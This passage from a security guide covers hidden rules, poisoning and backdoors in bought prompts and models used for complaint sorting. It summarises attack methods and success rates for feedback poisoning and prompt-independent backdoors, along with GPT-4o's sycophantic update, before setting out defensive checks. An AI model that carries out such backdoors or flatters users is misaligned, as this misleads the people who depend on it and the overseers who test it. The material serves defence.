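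The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them malicious. In a multiple-choice test, the model chose false financial news 80.7% of the time, up from 34%. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious votes all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concern other matters and don't counteract them.

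The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. Claims about an invented animal began to appear only at high volumes of malicious votes, and turned up in 16% of answers when 5,000 of 10,000 votes were malicious. Insecure programming habits spread more easily, perhaps because the model already knew them, and appeared in 60% of its code with just 200 malicious votes. The training method also mattered. With DPO, a common alternative, the paper reports 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers, which hardly supports its description of the effects as comparable.

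The complaint sorter chooses from four labels, so its task is closer to the multiple-choice test. But the heater's maker could attack it this way only if the provider collected votes from API customers, trained on them, and failed to filter out repetitive ones. The researchers couldn't test commercial providers' filters. The firm can ask its provider whether it trains on customers' requests or feedback.

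User feedback has changed a commercial model for everyone without an attacker being involved. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had looked good in the company's tests but flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the training signals, which probably contributed to the change.

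OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous model, a process that took about 24 hours. It could do this so quickly because it still had the previous model, which didn't have the fault. If the fault had come from poisoned pretraining data, the previous model might have had it too.

### Backdoored models that survive a new prompt

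A customer who distrusts its prompt supplier can write a new prompt, but this may not help if the model itself has a backdoor. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, asked whether a dishonest model provider could plant one that worked with whatever prompt the customer brought. They fine-tuned existing models on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, minimising

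error on the examples + *λ* × distance from the original weights

The second term, weighted by *λ*, keeps the model close to its original state so that it can still do other tasks. The researchers also found that this term helped the backdoor work with new prompts.

The researchers used one prompt to plant a backdoor for judging film reviews, then tested the backdoor with 12 others. On the largest model, which had 6 billion parameters, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with every prompt. The prompts that judged ordinary reviews most accurately also tended to make the backdoor most effective, so a customer who looked for the best prompt would be helping the attacker.

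Other tasks gave less consistent results. On news stories with four possible labels, the attack succeeded 59% of the time on the largest model and 90% on a smaller one. The backdoor could also damage unrelated abilities. After the film-review attack, the largest model's score for translating German fell from 28.5 to 11.8. A firm that used the model only to sort complaints would not notice this loss.

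A customer who held the weights could largely remove the backdoor with little fine-tuning. On a model with 2.7 billion parameters, originally trained for 400,000 steps, 500 steps of fine-tuning on published books reduced the backdoor's success rate from 97% to 6%. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles reduced it only to 37%.

The complaint firm has no access to its model's weights, and Kandpal and colleagues found no reliable defence that used the prompt alone. Including the trigger in the prompt's worked examples, with correct labels, weakened the backdoor, though less in larger models. The firm would need to know the trigger to do this, but it could guess a few, and it would lose little by including some correctly labelled complaints about heaters.

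Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) did the same in *BADBONE* for image models whose customers tune their own prompts. The attacker tunes a prompt as the customer would, then adjusts the model so that a small white square triggers the backdoor when that prompt is present, and repeats both steps. The attacker never touches the customer's prompt. The process took about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor for the smallest model.

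Across three models and three sets of pictures, the attack success rate was mostly between 97% and 99%, compared with 10% to 23% for clean models. It stayed above 97% when the customer used a different form of prompt, and the square worked in the middle of the picture as well as in the corner. The square had no measurable effect without a learned prompt, so a customer who tested the model before tuning a prompt would not detect the attack.

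The backdoored models were also better at the customer's task, because the attacker had trained them on similar pictures. On pictures of everyday objects, one backdoored model reached 91.0% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for the clean version. A customer comparing the two would almost certainly choose the backdoored one.

Yang and colleagues tested six defences and consider them largely ineffective. Two detectors flagged none of the backdoored models they were tested on, and a third reliably detected backdoors in only one of the three model designs. One of the three repair methods, CLP, removed the backdoor but cut accuracy from 77.5% to 52.1%. They count this as a failure, but the clean version of that model scored only 54.1%, so most of the lost accuracy was a gain that had come with the attack.

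The attacker has to know roughly what the customer will use the model for. When Yang and colleagues prepared a model with pictures of faces and then used it to recognise everyday objects, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, but the model's accuracy was 11.5%, little better than guessing. The customer also has to match the model's categories to its own as the attacker recommends.

A model fine-tuned by someone else can be worse than it looks, even if it has no backdoor. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) trained two small language models to sort security alerts, a job much like sorting complaints. They added 100 malicious alerts from a user, Alice, to the training data, all labelled harmless. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test, while their accuracy on ordinary alerts rose from about 18% to 82.7%.

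Karlsen and Eilertsen call this a perfect backdoor, but their figures suggest a simpler explanation. One of the models had scored 17.3% before the training, and 17.3% and 82.7% add up to exactly 100%. That would happen if the original model called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert harmless. About 85% of the alerts were harmless, so a model that called them all harmless would still score well. If this is what happened, the models dismissed everyone's alerts, not just Alice's, and a buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would have mistaken a useless model for a big improvement.

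## Testing a supplied prompt and choosing safeguards

The complaint firm could make the same mistake with a prompt if it checked only overall accuracy. Its acceptance procedure also has to cover the few complaints a supplier might target and the changes other people could make after the sale. The procedure has seven steps, ordered so that the firm reads the prompt to learn what to test, then tests it before committing to a version.

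### Getting the prompt and reading it

The firm first asks the supplier for the complete prompt file, including the worked examples, the model name, and any web address or permission to use other software. It then sends an invented complaint through its own system, copies the request just before it leaves, and compares the copy with the file. If the request contains a sentence that the file doesn't, a software package or a colleague added it. This step exposes a supplier who hid a redirect in the settings, but it doesn't catch anyone who changes the prompt later, or a relay, which receives the request only after the firm has copied it.

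Next, an employee who knows how the firm sorts complaints lists every condition in the prompt and finds out who asked for it. The employee needs a version of the file that displays every character. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide to a list of risks from the security nonprofit OWASP, warns that some characters don't show on a screen but still reach the model. Even a careful reader would miss a rule written in them. A short program can list all the unusual characters in the file, and a prompt for sorting English complaints has little need for them.

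A model should also check the prompt one sentence at a time, because asking about each sentence caught more hidden rules than asking about the whole prompt. NIST cautions that attackers can fool models used as detectors, and that a detector may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors. The firm should therefore use an auditing model from a different company than the one that made the model sorting the complaints. If any sentence in the prompt seems to be addressed to an auditor, the firm can reject the prompt without further testing.

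Reading a supplied prompt reveals an explicit rule about heaters. A reader can miss correctly labelled examples that all happen to mention one brand, and reading is no use against a learned prompt.

### Comparing it with a plain prompt

For the third step, the firm's staff write their own plain prompt, perhaps a page of rules with a few examples. They run both prompts on the same complaints, using the model and route that the sorter will use in service. The supplier shouldn't have seen these complaints, or it could adjust its prompt to do well on them.

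The number of complaints they need depends on how often the backdoor goes off. In the earlier example, 0.2% of complaints name the heater model that triggers it, and the attack succeeds on 95% of those. The probability that a randomly chosen complaint produces a failure is

*p* = 0.002 × 0.95 = 0.0019

Each complaint shows nothing with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent complaints all show nothing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The firm wants this to be only 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms of both sides gives

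*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) = −2.9957 / −0.0019018 ≈ 1,575

The firm receives 1,575 complaints in less than four hours, so the test is quick to run. The test has a 95% chance of producing at least one backdoor failure, but the firm might not notice it. On average, the backdoor would misfile about three of the complaints, while a prompt with 92% clean accuracy would mislabel about 126 through ordinary error.

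With the second prompt, staff can read only the complaints on which the two prompts disagree, starting with those that the firm's own prompt labelled "safety" and the supplier's prompt didn't. Three complaints about the same heater would be easy to notice in that smaller set.

The calculation also assumes the test complaints resemble the ones the sorter will get later. If the firm tests in July, when only 0.02% of complaints mention the heater, it needs to test about 15,765 complaints for the same assurance.

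Targeted tests are far more efficient than random ones. A single safety complaint that names the right heater would trigger the backdoor 95% of the time, the same chance as with 1,575 random complaints. If the firm sells 400 products, it could write five safety complaints about each, 2,000 in all, and look for a product whose complaints produce more errors than the rest. It needs several complaints per product because even a prompt without a backdoor makes some mistakes.

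Random tests cannot find a secret trigger that never appears in ordinary complaints. In that case *p* is zero, so the chance of missing the trigger, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 1 however large *n* is. The formula for *n* gives no answer, because it divides by ln(1), which is zero. A supplier could create such a trigger by selling an odd phrase to people who want same-day attention, since nobody else would type it.

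Guessing the trigger isn't much more effective. The firm could try all 676 two-letter strings in an afternoon, but trying all of the roughly 309 million six-letter strings would take almost ten years at one a second. The firm also has no reason to think that the trigger has six letters.

Reading a plain-language prompt can reveal a secret trigger phrase that tests miss, because the text has to include the phrase somewhere. In a learned prompt, both reading and testing can miss a secret trigger.

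The comparison also misses a backdoor in the model's weights, because the backdoor could make both prompts give the same wrong label. Running some of the complaints through another company's model would help detect this. NIST notes that an evaluation measures a model at one moment and may underestimate attackers with more time, resources or luck. The firm should repeat the comparison whenever the supplier changes the prompt or the provider changes the model.

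### Keeping the approved prompt in place

Once the prompt has passed, the firm saves that version and records its hash, or fingerprint. Before each request, the firm's software computes the hash again and stops if it differs. The hash covers only the fixed part of the request, because the complaint and any recall notice vary.

The hash check blocks changes made through a hacked registry account, by a supplier who swaps the text after approval, or by an employee who edits the prompt without review. Someone who can change both the prompt and the recorded hash can defeat the check, so the firm should give those two permissions to different people. A relay can still alter the request after the check. If the supplier's original text was dishonest, the hash only confirms that the firm is still using it.

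Security specialists already recommend such controls for AI agents. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) advises signing lists of components and pinning their versions. Prompt Security describes ClawSec, a free tool that records the approved state of an agent's instruction files, detects tampering and restores the approved version. Prompt Security's example is a demonstration, so it doesn't show how ClawSec performs against a real intruder.

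The fifth step limits the harm a wrong answer can cause. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the list's advice is to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when the model is fooled. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, had already recommended treating the model itself as a possible attacker and denying it access to anything an attacker shouldn't have. It accepts a second model as an extra safeguard but not as the main one.

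The complaint firm's sorter can therefore return a label but can't close a complaint, issue a refund or send a message. These limits protect against a supplier, end user or relay that tries to make the sorter do something unusual. They don't prevent a false "other" label, because "other" is a permitted answer.

The firm needs two further limits for that. A simple word search, separate from the model, can send any complaint that mentions smoke, fire, burns or electric shocks to a person, whatever label the model gives it. No prompt can switch this search off, but it will produce false alarms and will miss a customer who writes that the heater "went funny".

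Staff can also read a random sample of the complaints labelled "other". Suppose there are 2,000 of these a day, 19 of them are misfiled heater complaints, and staff read 100 each day. They have about a 62% chance of finding at least one misfiled complaint on a given day, and about a 95% chance over three days. The sample can reveal misfiling whether the fault lies in the prompt, the relay or the weights. It wouldn't reveal a secret trigger that moves complaints into the safety queue, so staff should also occasionally check why an odd complaint reached that queue.

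The sixth step, logging, doesn't prevent tampering, but it lets the firm work out afterwards what happened. The software saves the exact text of each request as it is sent, along with the time, the model's name and the label that came back. Sending a 400-word prompt 10,000 times a day adds only about 25 megabytes a day to the log. If a software package starts adding a sentence to the prompt, the log shows when that began. The log doesn't record any changes a relay or the provider makes after the request is sent.

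The log is most valuable to the people whose complaints were misfiled. In the earlier example, the firm discovered the backdoor after 30 days, by which time it had misfiled 570 complaints. With a full log, the firm could run that month's complaints through a clean prompt and find most of the misfiled ones. If it had deleted each entry after a week, it would have lost most of those cases. The log also contains names and addresses, so the firm has to restrict access and set a deletion date that leaves enough time to discover a backdoor.

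Finally, the firm rehearses switching the live sorter back to an earlier prompt. Staff time the change and check the labels. They may discover that the provider has retired the model the old prompt worked on, or that the only colleague who can make the switch is on holiday.

Going back to an earlier version limits how long a bad prompt can do harm, whoever wrote it. However, an earlier version from the same supplier may contain the same hidden rule, so the firm should also practise switching to the prompt its own staff wrote. Neither switch removes a backdoor in the model's weights or a dishonest relay.

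### When the supplier won't show the prompt

NIST accepts that prompts can be commercial secrets, but it cites research in which a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of the prompts for some models and datasets.

If the supplier sells its prompt as a customised assistant, the firm could ask the hosting platform to list every condition in the prompt without revealing the wording, then check which ones it had asked for. The firm would also need the platform to guarantee that the assistant is still running the reviewed version, because it can't hash a text it doesn't have. Few buyers are important enough for a platform to do this on request.

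Contract terms are easier to get. The supplier can promise that the prompt contains no undeclared conditions, and can agree to give notice of every change, keep all earlier versions, let an independent auditor read the text, and pay for harm caused by a breach. Such terms deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose. They do little against an anonymous seller on a marketplace, or against someone who has taken over an honest supplier's account. Even under a good contract, the supplier pays for damage only after somebody has discovered it.

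The third possibility is to refuse the prompt, and for the complaint firm this is the best choice. The firm has to write a plain prompt for the comparison anyway, so it will have a replacement its staff can read. A secret prompt would have to be much better to justify the risk, and sorting complaints into four groups leaves little room for such an improvement. A secret prompt is more acceptable where mistakes do little harm and a person checks every result, as with first drafts of product descriptions.

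### Where NIST, OWASP and MITRE place a bought prompt

A firm that manages its risks with a published list may not find any of these steps on it, because the main lists have no obvious category for a prompt that someone else wrote.

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, published in March 2025, distinguishes four things an attacker of a generative model might control: training data, the model's parameters, the queries sent to it, and outside resources the model reads while running. The system prompt isn't among them. NIST describes direct prompt injection as coming from the user, whose text competes with higher-trust instructions from the application's designer, but in the complaint firm's case the dishonest supplier wrote those higher-trust instructions.

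A prompt that the software fetches from a registry could arguably count as an outside resource, which would make a hacked registry a case of indirect prompt injection. That reading is a stretch for a prompt the firm has pasted into its own code. NIST's supply-chain class doesn't clearly cover tampered prompts either. NIST acknowledges that AI systems depend on third-party software and plugins, but the attacks it describes in that class are data poisoning and model poisoning, and a tampered prompt changes neither the data nor the model.

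OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. According to Respan (2026), which sells testing services for AI systems, a community vote made up three-quarters of the ranking's weight, and a record of 6,639 classified incidents made up the rest. Prompt injection ranked first, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident numbers alone.

Respan defines prompt injection as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Whether a bought prompt qualifies depends on who the developer is. A hidden heater rule is an injection if the developer is the complaint firm, but not if it is the supplier, who intended the behaviour.

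Respan describes the supply-chain entry as covering training data, base models, adapters (small add-ons that modify a model), conversion tools and deployment platforms, but doesn't mention prompts. System prompts appear under "hidden context exposure", where the concern is that someone might read them. Two other entries cover consequences, whatever the cause. "Excessive agency" covers harmful actions, and "misinformation" covers wrong answers that a later system trusts. The misfiled heater complaint fits "misinformation" quite well, but a firm that looked there would learn about checking answers, not suppliers.

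OWASP names the problem in a separate list for AI agents, first published in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads that list, includes "dynamically loaded prompts" and "prompt packs" in its supply-chain entry. The definition quoted by the security newsletter writer disesdi covers third-party components that are malicious from the start and those tampered with in transit, so it applies to both the supplier and the relay. Invicti explains that the agent list applies when the model is an actor with tools and memory, while the older list applies when it is a component of an application. The complaint sorter is a component, but the most relevant warning for its owner is in the agent list, which is a good reason to follow OWASP's advice and read both.

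MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 サプライチェーン (Supply Chain)*, the Japanese translation of the supply-chain entry in OWASP's previous edition, links to an ATLAS technique called "ML Supply Chain Compromise", a name broad enough to include a bought prompt. An appendix to the 2026 edition maps all ten of its risks to ATLAS and eight other frameworks, but the mapping starts from OWASP's categories, so a risk without a clear category is hard to look up.

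MITRE also maintains CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's 2025 supply-chain risk to CWE-829, which covers functions taken from an untrusted source, and CWE-494, which covers code downloaded without an integrity check. If the firm treats prompts as code, a prompt that changes in a registry is a good example of CWE-494, and the hash check is the usual remedy. CWE-829 comes closer to describing the dishonest supplier, whose file would pass that check.

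These gaps also mean that OWASP's incident record can't show how often bought prompts cause incidents, because anyone classifying such an incident would have to file it under another heading.

### Who answers for the prompt

The lists classify attacks but don't assign responsibility for checking a bought prompt. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and OWASP's documents have no legal force of their own. Unless the parties agree how to divide the work, the supplier can say the firm approved the text, the firm can say it relied on an expert, and the provider can say its model followed instructions. The table shows one reasonable division, based on what each party can see and change.

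| Problem | Supplier | Customer | Model provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hidden rule | Declares every condition and its purpose | Reads and tests the prompt | Trains the model to object to plainly harmful instructions |
| A change after approval | Secures its accounts and announces new versions | Checks the hash and retests | Announces changes to the model and to its own instructions |
| A tampered request | Delivers plain text without network settings | Chooses the route and logs what it sends | Offers a way to verify answers, such as signatures |
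| A wrong label in service | Helps trace the cause and keeps old versions | Samples the labels and reruns affected complaints | Investigates faults that occur with several customers' prompts |

The customer should have final responsibility for accepting the prompt. Only the complaint firm knows that a smoking heater belongs with the safety team, and only it can see both the complaint and what happened next.

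That doesn't excuse a supplier who planted the rule, and the firm should be able to recover its losses from that supplier. But the people with the heaters have no contract with the supplier or the provider. The firm should give them a phone number for reporting danger, and those calls should not go through the sorter.
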